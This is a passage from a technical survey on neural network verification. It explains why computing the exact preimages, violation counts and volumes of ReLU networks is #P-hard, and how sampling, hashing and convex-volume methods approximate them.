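For 50 neurons, the formula gives 1,276 regions with two inputs and 2,369,936 with five, both far fewer than 2^50 (about 10^15). For a fixed number of inputs, R grows only as a power of n. If the number of inputs is at least n, however, R equals 2^n, so there is no reduction.

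Only three inputs of the VCAS networks vary, so at most R(21, 3) = 1,562 of the two million activation patterns, less than 0.1%, match any input. A region walk would need at most about 33,000 linear programs to find them.

Each added layer can multiply the number of regions. Within each region of the first layer, each second-layer neuron also switches on or off across a hyperplane, so the second layer can cut that region into up to R(n, d) parts. L layers of n neurons therefore have at most R(n, d)^L regions. For two layers of 50 neurons, this bound is 1.6 million regions with two inputs and 5.6 × 10^12 with five.

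Some networks really do multiply like this. With a single input x between 0 and 1, two neurons can compute

t = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding t into an identical layer folds the interval again, and each further layer doubles the number of regions. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 regions, while a single layer of 20 neurons on one input has at most 21. The preimage of the outputs above 1/2 then consists of 512 separate intervals, so merely writing it down takes time exponential in the depth.

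In the available measurements, trained networks have far fewer regions than the worst case allows. Gaines and Bi trained small networks on synthetic clustering problems and listed every region. The table shows their average region counts for networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer, alongside the worst-case product and the one-layer formula applied to the total number of neurons.

| Hidden layers | Total neurons | Regions found | One layer with as many neurons, at most | Worst-case product |
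|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 48 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| 4 | 64 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | 4.0 × 10^13 |

The second layer multiplied the count by 17, the third by 5 and the fourth by less than 3. In this setting the total number of neurons predicts the count well, and their arrangement in layers matters little. Vincent and Schwager give a similar rule of thumb, that the number of patterns that occur is closer to N^d than to 2^N for a network with N neurons.

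N^d is still large unless d is small. Vincent and Schwager report 10^5 to 10^6 regions within a chosen input set for networks with only a few hundred neurons, and their largest example, the camera-guided taxiing system, had about 100,000. Gaines and Bi tried to list the regions of a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs, but stopped at 8 million without finishing. The one-layer formula gives a maximum of over 10^12 regions for a network of that size.

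### Bisection with a decision verifier

The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues makes no use of linear regions. It needs only a decision verifier, and asks it up to two questions about each box:

- Does the box contain a violation? If not, the whole box is safe.
- Does the box contain a safe input? If not, the whole box is unsafe.

If a box contains both safe and unsafe inputs, the counter cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. The entirely unsafe boxes together form the preimage, and the violation rate is the share of the domain they cover. The counter works with any sound and complete verifier, so it benefits from improvements in decision verification. With an incomplete verifier, the count may be too high.

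In the two-neuron example, the unit square contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so the counter cuts it at x1 = 1/2. The left half (without the dividing line) is safe. The right half is mixed, and if the next cut is at x1 = 3/4, the strip beyond it is entirely unsafe. Two cuts have classified three quarters of the square. The remaining strip, between x1 = 1/2 and x1 = 3/4, contains the tips of the two prongs, which have slanted edges. Whenever the counter cuts a box that a slanted edge passes through, at least one of the halves is mixed again. No finite set of boxes can exactly fill a triangle, so with continuous inputs the procedure would never end. It ends because Marzari and colleagues assume a grid of inputs. In their own worked example, with steps of 0.01, the counter finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, a violation rate of 87.7%.

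The counter was tested on seven randomly generated networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and inputs between 0 and 1, where a positive output counted as a violation. It was also tested on property 2 for five ACAS Xu networks. The time limit was 24 hours.

| Networks | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three random networks | 2 | violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%, in 234, 196 and 210 minutes |
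| Three random networks | 5 | no answer after 24 hours |
| One random network | 10 | no answer after 24 hours |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | 5 | no answer after 24 hours |

More than three hours is a long time for 64 neurons and two inputs, since the one-layer formula gives only 2,081 regions for that size. One reason may be the verifier, a branch-and-bound tool from 2018 that ran on a desktop computer. A current verifier would probably be much faster, but it would not remove the steep growth from two inputs to five, which has a geometric cause.

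### Boxes along a slanted boundary

Dividing a domain with d inputs, each between 0 and 1, into cells of side r gives r^−(d−1) columns of cells parallel to the last axis. A slanted boundary that spans the domain passes through at least one cell in every column. If the boundary is not too steep, it passes through only a few cells per column, because its height changes little across a width of r. It therefore passes through on the order of r^−(d−1) cells in total.

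Each of these cells contains both safe and unsafe points, so bisection cannot classify any larger box around it as wholly safe or unsafe and must keep splitting down to resolution r. With r = 0.01, there are about 100 such cells for two inputs, 10^8 for five and 10^18 for ten. Halving r doubles the number for two inputs and multiplies it by 16 for five.

In the two-neuron example, we can count the mixed boxes exactly. Each slanted edge in the undecided strip runs diagonally across a width of 1/4, so dividing the strip into boxes of side r leaves 1/(2r) mixed boxes, with a total area of r/2. When r is 1/128, there are 64 mixed boxes. The vertical edge at x1 = 3/4 needed only one cut because it is parallel to an axis.

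Matoba and Fleuret measured the same effect on the horizontal collision avoidance problem, which has three inputs. They divided each input into g steps and recorded the share of cells whose eight corners do not all receive the same advisory. Multiplying that share by g³ gives the number of such cells.

| Steps per input | Share of cells on a boundary | Number of such cells |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.13% | about 3,300 |
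| 80 | 2.53% | about 13,000 |
| 120 | 1.68% | about 29,000 |
| 160 | 1.27% | about 52,000 |
| 200 | 1.01% | about 80,000 |

A grid five times finer has about 5² = 25 times as many boundary cells, as the argument predicts for d = 3. These cells also cause errors in the safety analysis of Julian and Kochenderfer, who follow an encounter through time on a grid. A boundary cell can trigger more than one advisory, and a worst-case analysis has to allow for all of them. The computed set of reachable states is therefore too large, and the excess can grow with every time step. Exact preimages of the advisories avoid this error because their edges lie on the true decision boundaries.

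The argument explains much of why the exact counter failed with five inputs. If the random networks used steps of 0.01, as in the worked example, then going from two inputs to five multiplies the number of boundary cells by a million. If the time per cell stayed the same, a three-hour run would take more than three centuries.

Polytopes that follow the neurons' boundaries avoid this problem. The counter's test networks have 64 neurons in two layers. Gaines and Bi listed all the regions of networks with five inputs and 64 neurons in four layers, and found about 5 million on average, a twentieth of the 10^8 boundary boxes. This number does not depend on how fine the grid is. The work saved is less than twentyfold, because each region can need up to 64 linear programs. With ten inputs, the one-layer formula allows about 1.8 × 10^11 regions for 64 neurons, so using these polytopes only delays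 the point at which there are too many regions to list.

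## Why exact computation is #P-hard

Every exact method above becomes slow as a network gains inputs or neurons, and complexity theory gives strong evidence that no exact algorithm will avoid this. A fast exact algorithm for counting or measuring violations could be used to quickly solve every problem in #P, a large class of counting problems, many of which have no known fast algorithm.

The usual proof, from Marzari and colleagues, translates logical formulas into networks. It works if inputs can only be 0 or 1, but fails if they can also take values in between. Results from geometry prove #P-hardness in that case, even for a network with no hidden layer.

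### Decision problems and counting problems

A yes/no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A satisfying assignment is the certificate, since checking it takes one pass through the formula.

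#P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many certificates exist. For example, #3-SAT asks how many assignments satisfy a formula.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time method for solving A using a solver for B. If such a reduction exists, B is at least as hard as A, up to polynomial factors. A problem is #P-hard if every problem in #P reduces to it, and #P-complete if it is also in #P. NP-hard and NP-complete are defined the same way for NP.

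Two kinds of reduction can establish #P-hardness. A parsimonious reduction from problem A to problem B turns each instance of A into one instance of B with the same number of solutions. A Turing reduction (or Cook reduction) can call the solver for B several times and do arithmetic on the answers. *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers (Extended Version)* (2025), for instance, uses two calls to prove that a counting problem about concurrent programs is #P-complete.

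Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and it can be much harder. Suppose n workers must fill n jobs and each worker can do only some of them. A fast algorithm can find a complete matching of workers to jobs if there is one, but counting all the complete matchings is #P-complete. The count equals the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, which is a sum like the determinant but with every sign positive.

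### Turning a formula into a network

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that decision verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They argued that the problem is in NP because a violating input is a certificate that anyone can check by running the network. This argument has a gap, because a real number can have arbitrarily many digits and so might not be a short certificate. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) filled the gap by using the activation pattern as the certificate. Fixing the pattern leaves only a linear program, and a linear program with a solution always has one with reasonably few digits.

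For NP-hardness, Katz and colleagues reduced 3-SAT to verification. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three small gadgets reproduce the logic:

- Negation: 1 − x
- Clause: y = 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's literals
- Conjunction: the sum of all the clause outputs

If all of a clause's literals are 0, then s = 0 and the clause outputs 0. If any literal is 1, then s is at least 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the clause outputs exactly 1. With m clauses, the final sum therefore equals m if and only if the assignment satisfies all of them.

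Take the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3). Its clause outputs are

- y1 = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)
- y2 = 1 − max(0, 1 − (1 − x1) − x3) = 1 − max(0, x1 − x3)

and the network's output is y = y1 + y2. This network has two ReLU neurons, like the earlier example. The property is that y never reaches 2, so a violation is an input with y = 2.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | y1 | y2 | y | Satisfies the formula |
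|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, and the same four inputs violate the property. Marzari and colleagues observed that satisfying assignments and violating inputs always match one-to-one, so the reduction is parsimonious. Since #3-SAT is #P-complete, #DNN-Verification is #P-hard. The problem is also in #P, and therefore #P-complete, because running the network on a grid point checks in polynomial time whether that point violates the property. The one-to-one match is essential because the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete.

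Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) had already proved #P-hardness for binarized networks in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. They also translated clauses into neurons, but because the inputs to these networks take only the values −1 and 1, they did not have to deal with values in between.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

Marzari and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that inputs are 0 or 1, but the proof depends on this assumption. Without it, the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the example would count as a violation, because it gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 1, even though it does not correspond to any assignment.

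With continuous inputs, y = 2 exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ x1, so the preimage is a polytope inside the unit cube. For a fixed x1, the allowed values of x2 form an interval of length x1 and those of x3 an interval of length 1 − x1. The volume is therefore the integral of x1(1 − x1) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, whereas half of the Boolean assignments satisfy the formula. A grid gives other values, depending on its spacing.

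| Input values allowed | Violations | Points in the domain | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| steps of 0.5 | 10 | 27 | 37.0% |
| steps of 0.1 | 286 | 1,331 | 21.5% |
| steps of 0.01 | 176,851 | 1,030,301 | 17.2% |
| all real numbers from 0 to 1 | infinitely many | infinitely many | 16.7% (by volume) |

Even the yes/no answer can be wrong. The formula

(x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)

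has no satisfying assignment, because each of the four assignments fails one clause. Its network still reaches the output 4 at (0.5, 0.5), where the literals of every clause add up to 1. The same happens with any formula whose clauses all have at least two literals, since setting every input to 0.5 satisfies each clause gadget. In effect, the network replaces each clause with a linear inequality, and linear programming can quickly tell whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The reduction therefore proves nothing about continuous inputs without an additional gadget that excludes the values in between.

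Katz and colleagues tried to supply one. For a small ε, their gadget computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for each input, and they require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass. Sälzer and Lange showed that in fact every input from 0 to 1 passes if ε is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.1, for example, x = 0.5 gives 0, which is within the permitted range. Katz and colleagues corrected the gadget in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange give a different correction:

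max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2.

This equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses another exact gadget, x − max(0, 2x − 1), to turn logical formulas into 96 test problems for verifiers. For x between 0 and 1, this gadget equals the distance from x to the nearer endpoint.

The decision problem is NP-hard for continuous inputs. Sälzer and Lange proved that this remains true for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to any input domain that contains an open set, so the problem stays hard on a smaller box or a domain of a different shape.

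An exact gadget also fixes the counting proof. Requiring every gadget to output zero restricts the inputs to the corners of the cube, so the preimage is exactly the set of satisfying assignments. Counting the points in a finite preimage is therefore #P-hard even if inputs can be any real numbers. But this preimage always has zero volume, so the argument does not show that volume is hard to compute.

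### From points to volumes

To get a volume, we can replace each point with a small cube by letting each input lie within δ of 0 or 1. The second exact gadget can enforce this if we require its output to be at most δ instead of zero. The permitted inputs then form 2^n cubes of side δ, one at each corner of the unit cube.

The threshold on the clauses also has to change. If the nearest corner satisfies a clause, the clause outputs at least 1 − δ. If the corner does not satisfy it, the clause outputs at most 3δ. Requiring the sum of the m clause outputs to be at least m − 1/2 separates the two cases, provided that δ is less than 1/6 and at most 1/(2m). The preimage then consists of the complete small cubes at the satisfying corners, so

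volume = (number of satisfying assignments) × δ^n.

In the example, δ = 0.1 gives a volume of 4 × 0.001 = 0.004. Dividing the volume by δ^n gives the number of satisfying assignments, so computing the exact volume of a ReLU network's preimage is #P-hard.

Later work on verification switches between counts and volumes. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) poses the problem as computing the volume of a set of violations, but attributes the difficulty of estimating rare violations to "the underlying counting problem". Both quantities are hard to compute, but a hardness proof for one does not automatically apply to the other, as the isolated points show.

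A new result for networks with only one input also runs into the difference between discrete and continuous inputs. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, encode a whole assignment in a single number between 0 and 1, with one base-4 digit per variable. The digit is 1 for true and 3 for false, so the assignment true, false, true becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

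The network reads the digits one at a time, checks each clause and outputs the number of unsatisfied clauses. It has three neurons per layer, and its depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses. The choice of digits leaves gaps between the codes: numbers whose first digit is 1 lie below 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 start at 3/4, so a continuous function can change value in between. With ordinary binary digits, the function would have to jump at 1/2.

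The network's zeros among the 2^n codes correspond one-to-one to the satisfying assignments, so counting these zeros is #P-complete. A deep network can therefore be hard to analyse even with one input and three neurons per layer. For arbitrary real inputs, Bournez and colleagues add a fourth neuron per layer and a gadget that filters out numbers far from any code. They thereby prove that the decision problem is NP-complete at width 4, but leave open whether the counting result extends to arbitrary real inputs.

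### The volume of a cube cut by one half-space

Computing the volume of a preimage can be #P-hard even when a single inequality defines the preimage. The small-cube construction does not show this, because it produces a complicated preimage, possibly with exponentially many pieces. Its volume might be hard to compute only because the preimage is hard to describe.

Consider a network with no hidden layer,

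y = b − a1·x1 − a2·x2 − … − an·xn,

where b and the weights are positive whole numbers and each input lies between 0 and 1. The preimage of the outputs y ≥ 0 is the part of the cube on one side of a hyperplane. It is never empty, because it contains the all-zero input. More generally, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, the decision problem for networks without ReLUs reduces to linear programming.

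Measuring this set is harder. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing a polyhedron's volume is as hard as computing a permanent, whether the input lists its faces or its vertices. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) credit Khachiyan, as well as Dyer and Frieze, with showing that computing the volume of explicitly described polytopes is #P-hard. The problem is already hard for a cube cut by one linear inequality, and Ando and Kijima (2016), in *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope*, call computing this volume "a well-known #P-hard problem". They call the shape a knapsack polytope because the inequality resembles the weight limit of a knapsack.

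A formula for the volume shows where the difficulty comes from. Write V(t) for the volume of the part of the cube where a1·x1 + … + an·xn ≤ t. Without the upper limits on the inputs, this region would be a simplex (the n-dimensional version of a triangle) with volume t^n / (n!·a1⋯an). Points where some input exceeds 1 have to be subtracted, points where two inputs exceed 1 have then been subtracted twice, and so on. The result is

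V(t) = 1/(n!·a1⋯an) × Σ (−1)^|v| (t − a·v)^n,

where the sum runs over all corners v of the cube with a·v ≤ t, a·v is the weighted sum at v, and |v| is the number of ones in v. Marichal and Mossinghoff (2006), in *Slices, Slabs, and Sections of the Unit Hypercube*, derive several formulas for such volumes and trace the problem back to Pólya's doctoral thesis.

The sum has one term for each corner that satisfies the inequality, and there can be up to 2^n of them. A slow formula does not prove that the problem is hard, since a faster method might exist. But an exact volume solver can be used to count the corners:

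1. Let t vary from a whole number b to b + 1. The same corners contribute throughout, so V(t) is a polynomial of degree at most n, and n + 1 exact volumes determine it. Multiplying its t^n coefficient by n!·a1⋯an gives the number of corners with an even number of ones, minus the number with an odd number of ones, among those with a·v ≤ b.
2. To separate the corners by their number of ones, add a large number M to every weight and kM to the threshold. The new inequality admits every corner with fewer than k ones and no corner with more than k. A corner with exactly k ones passes only if a·v ≤ b. The numbers of corners with fewer than k ones are known binomial coefficients, so the difference from step 1 reveals how many corners with exactly k ones pass.
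3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to n and add up the results.

The second step is necessary because corners can cancel. For the inequality x1 + 2·x2 ≤ t with t between 1 and 2, the corners (0, 0) and (1, 0) contribute, and the area is

V(t) = (t² − (t − 1)²)/4 = (2t − 1)/4.

The t² terms cancel because one corner has an even number of ones and the other has an odd number. The first step alone would return zero, even though two corners satisfy the inequality.

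The method uses (n + 1)² exact volumes in total to count the 0/1 solutions of one inequality. This is equivalent to counting the selections of items that fit into a knapsack, which is #P-complete. This Turing reduction proves that computing the volume of a preimage is #P-hard even for a single linear unit.

### Small weights and one hidden layer

The single-inequality case is hard only when the weights can have many digits. Ando and Kijima note that counting knapsack solutions takes only polynomial time if the numbers are bounded by a power of n. A program can go through the inputs one at a time and keep a table of how many corners have each weighted sum and each number of ones. This table contains everything the volume formula needs. The table has about 255 million entries for a unit with 1,000 inputs and whole-number weights from 1 to 255, which is manageable.

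Exact computation becomes hard again with one hidden layer, even if all the layer's weights are −1, 0 or 1. The construction reuses the original clause gadget, but with continuous inputs and no gadget to exclude values between 0 and 1. The clause (not xi or xj) becomes 1 − max(0, xi − xj), which equals 1 exactly when xi ≤ xj. For a formula made only of such clauses, the violations are the inputs that satisfy all the corresponding order constraints.

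The volume of this set is a matter of counting orderings. Apart from ties, which have zero volume, every point of the cube puts its n coordinates in some order from smallest to largest. There are n! possible orders, and by symmetry each occupies a share 1/n! of the cube. The preimage therefore has volume

(number of orders that obey the constraints) / n!.

If three inputs satisfy x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ x3, then x1 is the smallest. This is true in two of the six possible orderings, so the volume is 1/3.

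Brightwell and Winkler proved that counting the orders that obey a list of such constraints is #P-complete. Lovász and Simonovits call this a strong improvement on earlier proofs that computing volume is hard. The preimage is again a single polytope with a short description, and finding a point in it is trivial because all inputs can be equal. So limiting the precision of a network's weights does not make exact volumes easy to compute in general.

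### Counting linear regions

Exact methods that walk from region to region take time roughly proportional to the number of linear regions, so knowing this number in advance would help. Stargalla and colleagues proved that computing it exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a linear region. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a network has more than one region.

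The region-count formula given earlier gives only the maximum number of regions, so it does not avoid this difficulty. A network has fewer regions when its switching hyperplanes are parallel or meet in special ways, as they do in the order-constraint networks. The neurons max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x3) and max(0, x1 − x3) switch on three planes in three-dimensional space, for which the formula allows eight regions. However, if x1 > x2 and x2 > x3, then x1 > x3, so the third neuron cannot be off when the first two are on. Similarly, it cannot be on when the first two are off, which leaves six regions.

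For a larger set of such neurons, we can draw a graph with one node per input and one edge per neuron. Each full-dimensional region then corresponds to a way of directing every edge without creating a cycle. Counting the ways to do this is known to be #P-hard.

Counting regions is harder still for networks with two or more hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues show that even deciding whether such a network has more than one region is NP-hard. However, for three of the six definitions of a region, an algorithm can count the regions using polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

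A network with many regions can still have a simple preimage. The constraints x1 ≤ x2 ≤ … ≤ xn need n − 1 neurons, which can each be on or off independently, so the network has 2^(n−1) regions. With 21 inputs, that is over a million. The inputs that obey all the constraints form a single polytope, described by 20 inequalities and the limits of the cube. Its volume is 1/21!, since only one of the 21! possible orders is allowed. The hardness of counting regions therefore makes the running time of a region walk hard to predict, but does not by itself show that the preimage is hard to find.

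### Describing, counting and measuring

"Computing the preimage" can mean describing the set, counting its points or measuring its volume. The networks in this section and the earlier network whose layers repeatedly fold an interval show that some of these tasks can be much harder than others.

| Network | Finding one violation | Pieces in the preimage | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear unit with positive weights | trivial | 1 polytope | #P-hard |
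| Order constraints | trivial | 1 polytope | #P-hard |
| 3-SAT formula with an exact 0/1 gadget | NP-hard | up to 2^n points | always 0 |
| 3-SAT formula with small cubes | NP-hard | up to 2^n cubes | #P-hard |
| Folding network with L layers | trivial | 2^(L−1) intervals | always 1/2 |

The folding network's preimage of the outputs above 1/2 is long to list but easy to measure, the reverse of the single linear unit. Each of the network's linear pieces covers the whole output range from 0 to 1 at a constant rate, so exactly half of each piece is in the preimage. The preimage's total length is therefore 1/2, regardless of the number of layers.

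How hard a preimage is to describe also depends on what the description is for. The network together with the output condition is already a short, exact description that is enough to test whether a given input belongs to the preimage. It is much less useful for finding the preimage's extent or its separate pieces. A list of polytopes makes those tasks easy, since linear programming can find each polytope's extent in any direction, but the list can be exponentially long.

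Computing the volume of a preimage can be hard even after all its polytopes have been listed. The preimage for a single linear unit is just one polytope, but computing its exact volume is still #P-hard when the number of inputs can grow. For some polytopes, the exact volume is a fraction whose denominator has exponentially many digits, so no polynomial-time program could print it. The volume problem is not #P-complete because volumes can be fractions, and #P contains only problems whose answers are whole-number counts.

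Exact coverage is also hard to compute, because its denominator is the volume of the preimage. For the single linear unit, the box in which every input is at most b/(a1 + … + an) lies inside the preimage if b is at most the sum of the weights. The volume of this box is easy to compute, and dividing it by the box's exact coverage would give the volume of the preimage. A method can therefore return a provably correct inner bound without any efficient way to calculate exactly how much of the preimage the bound covers.

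## What #P-hardness rules out and what it permits

Papers on preimages often cite #P-hardness as the reason methods do not scale. Marzari and colleagues (2026), for example, describe the scalability of provable methods as "fundamentally limited by the #P-hardness of the problem". But #P-hardness implies only that no polynomial-time algorithm computes exact counts or volumes for all networks, unless every problem in #P has such an algorithm too. A method that tolerates some error, or that handles only networks with few inputs, may still be fast.

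### Worst cases and trained networks

Hardness is a property of an infinite family of problems with ever-larger networks. A single network has one exact violation rate, and a program that prints this number is fast, so no single network is hard in the complexity-theoretic sense.

The hard networks in the proofs are constructed to encode logical formulas, knapsack problems or order constraints, not trained on data. Whether training tends to produce equally hard networks is an open question. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) point out that only very specific assumptions would guarantee that a network has few linear regions that are easy to list, and that networks trained on real data may not satisfy those assumptions. Small, sparse weights do not guarantee this, because the hard networks in their paper have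 them.

Yes/no verification is NP-hard, yet the best tool answered 94% of the regular instances in the 2026 competition. But the competition covers only a selection of instances, and it is hard to tell in advance how long an exact method will take on a new network. Stargalla and colleagues show that, under common complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor for networks with two or more hidden layers.

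The exact counter failed on five-input networks because of the huge number of boxes along slanted boundaries. #P-hardness was not the cause, since exact computation takes polynomial time when the number of inputs and layers is fixed, as explained below.

### Additive error

The easiest way around the hardness is to accept an additive error, meaning that the estimate may differ from the true violation rate p by up to ε. It is enough to draw n inputs independently and uniformly from the domain, run the network on each and report the share that violates the property. Each draw is like tossing a biased coin that shows "violation" with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a bad estimate:

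P(|estimate − p| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable probability of failure, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 38,005 samples. The number of samples does not depend on the number of inputs or neurons, which affect only how long each run of the network takes. The same number is therefore enough for the two-neuron example and for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In the two-neuron example, where p is 31.25%, the estimate would fall between 30.25% and 32.25% with probability at least 99.9%.

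This does not contradict #P-hardness, because the number of samples grows with 1/ε² and recovering an exact count from a volume requires a tiny ε. In the small-cube construction with three variables and cubes of side 0.1, each satisfying assignment adds 0.001 to the volume, so the error must stay below 0.0005. That takes about 15 million samples, and each further variable multiplies the number by at least 100. *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2014) measures the running time of such algorithms against 1/ε. A running time that is polynomial in 1/ε can still be exponential in the number of digits of precision.

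Fewer samples are enough to show that violations are rare, provided that none turn up. If the violation rate were above 1 − R, the chance of drawing n safe inputs in a row would be below R^n. So if

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(R)

samples contain no violation, the rate is at most 1 − R with confidence 1 − δ. Marzari and colleagues use this bound to check individual boxes. With R = 0.999 and δ = 0.001, it requires 6,905 samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require 3.8 million for an additive error of 0.001. No number of clean samples can prove that the rate is exactly zero, however.

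### Relative error and rare violations

An additive error of 0.01 is of little use if the true rate p is one in a million. In that case we want a bound on the relative error, so the estimate must lie between p/(1 + ε) and p·(1 + ε).

Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of p to within a given factor for every network. Such an estimate must be zero exactly when p is zero, so it could be used to decide whether a violation exists, which is NP-hard. The same argument applies to volumes, because the preimage in the small-cube construction has positive volume exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A larger tolerance does not help, because even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a million must be zero when p is zero and positive otherwise.

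*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* reaches the same conclusion for randomised algorithms on binarized networks. A polynomial-time scheme with relative error would imply NP = RP, which few researchers expect. RP is the class of yes/no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever giving a false "yes".

Uniform sampling needs more samples when the preimage fills a smaller fraction p of the input region. By a Chernoff bound, 3·ln(2/δ)/(ε²p) samples are enough to estimate p within relative error ε, with failure probability at most δ. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001.

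| True violation rate | Samples for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 31.25% | about 7,300 |
| 1% | about 228,000 |
| 0.01% | about 23 million |
| 0.0001% | about 2.3 billion |

Chistikov and colleagues note that, for a fixed relative error, sampling needs at least on the order of 1/p samples, where p is the violation rate. That error is therefore easy to achieve if the rate is known to be either zero or at least 1%. The problem is hard only because violations can be extremely rare, as they often are in safety work.

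The same argument limits approximate preimages. Suppose a method guarantees an inner bound with coverage of at least c, where c is any positive number. Whenever the preimage has positive volume, the method must return a set with positive volume, so it also solves an NP-hard problem. So the provable methods that Marzari and colleagues criticise do face a worst-case barrier, but it comes from NP-hardness and would remain even if exact counting were not required.

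Marzari and colleagues propose a probabilistic version of the problem that allows some wrong points, but this does not remove the barrier. If an algorithm met their conditions, we could draw random points from its boxes and run the network on them. Each point would be a violation with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error rate, so a few draws would almost certainly produce one. An algorithm that met the conditions for every network in polynomial time would again imply NP = RP. Their method trains decision trees on uniform samples, so it cannot find a violating region that all the samples miss.

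### Approximate counting with a decision solver

For any counting problem in #P, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within a chosen relative error if it can put yes/no questions to an NP solver and each answer counts as one step. Chistikov and colleagues state this classic result, which goes back to work by Stockmeyer, Sipser, and Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani.

The algorithm uses random hashing. It writes each input as a string of bits, picks a random subset of the bits and requires their sum to be even or odd, chosen by coin toss. About half of the violations satisfy this condition, wherever they are in the domain, and each further condition roughly halves the number again. If there are a million violations, about 61 remain after 14 conditions, and the solver can list them one at a time by excluding those it has already found. If it finds 59, the estimate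 is 59 × 2^14, or 966,656. Repeating the procedure and taking the median makes a bad estimate unlikely.

The million violations could be spread among 2^200 possible inputs, where uniform sampling would almost certainly never find one. Chistikov and colleagues therefore regard the two techniques as complementary, with sampling better for common events and hashing better for very rare ones.

Since #DNN-Verification is in #P, the result applies to neural networks with a finite grid of inputs. In this sense, approximate counting is only a little harder than yes/no verification, however hard exact counting is. However, the solver must handle the parity conditions as well as the network. Inputs that satisfy a parity condition are scattered across the whole domain, so the condition is of little use to a verifier that computes linear bounds over boxes.

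A SAT solver, which works on logical formulas, can handle parity conditions directly. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* uses one in its tool NPAQ, which translates a binarized network into a formula. The translation must preserve the number of solutions. Ordinary translations preserve only whether a solution exists, and the auxiliary variables they introduce can turn one solution into several.

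NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within a limit of 24 hours each, and its running time did not depend on how large the counts were. The problems came from 84 networks with one to three hidden layers of 20 to 200 units, the largest with 53,010 parameters. Such problems are #P-hard to solve exactly and NP-hard to approximate, so the success rate is good evidence that the worst case is not typical, at least for small binarized networks.

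### Measuring convex pieces

Some preimage volumes are #P-hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate, even without a solver. For a single linear unit or a set of order constraints, the preimage is one convex polytope, and a randomised algorithm can estimate the volume of a convex set to within any chosen relative error in polynomial time.

Uniform sampling from a surrounding box would not achieve this. In 20 dimensions, a ball that just fits inside a cube fills only about 2.5 × 10^−8 of it. The basic algorithm avoids this problem by working in stages:

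1. Start with a small ball inside the convex set. Its volume is known.
2. Enlarge the ball by a factor of 2^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions, and keep only the part inside the convex set. The volume of this part at most doubles at each stage.
3. Use a random walk to draw nearly uniform points from the new part, and measure the share that falls in the previous one. This share is at least one half, so a moderate number of points is enough.
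4. Continue until the ball contains the whole set, then combine the measured shares with the volume of the first ball.

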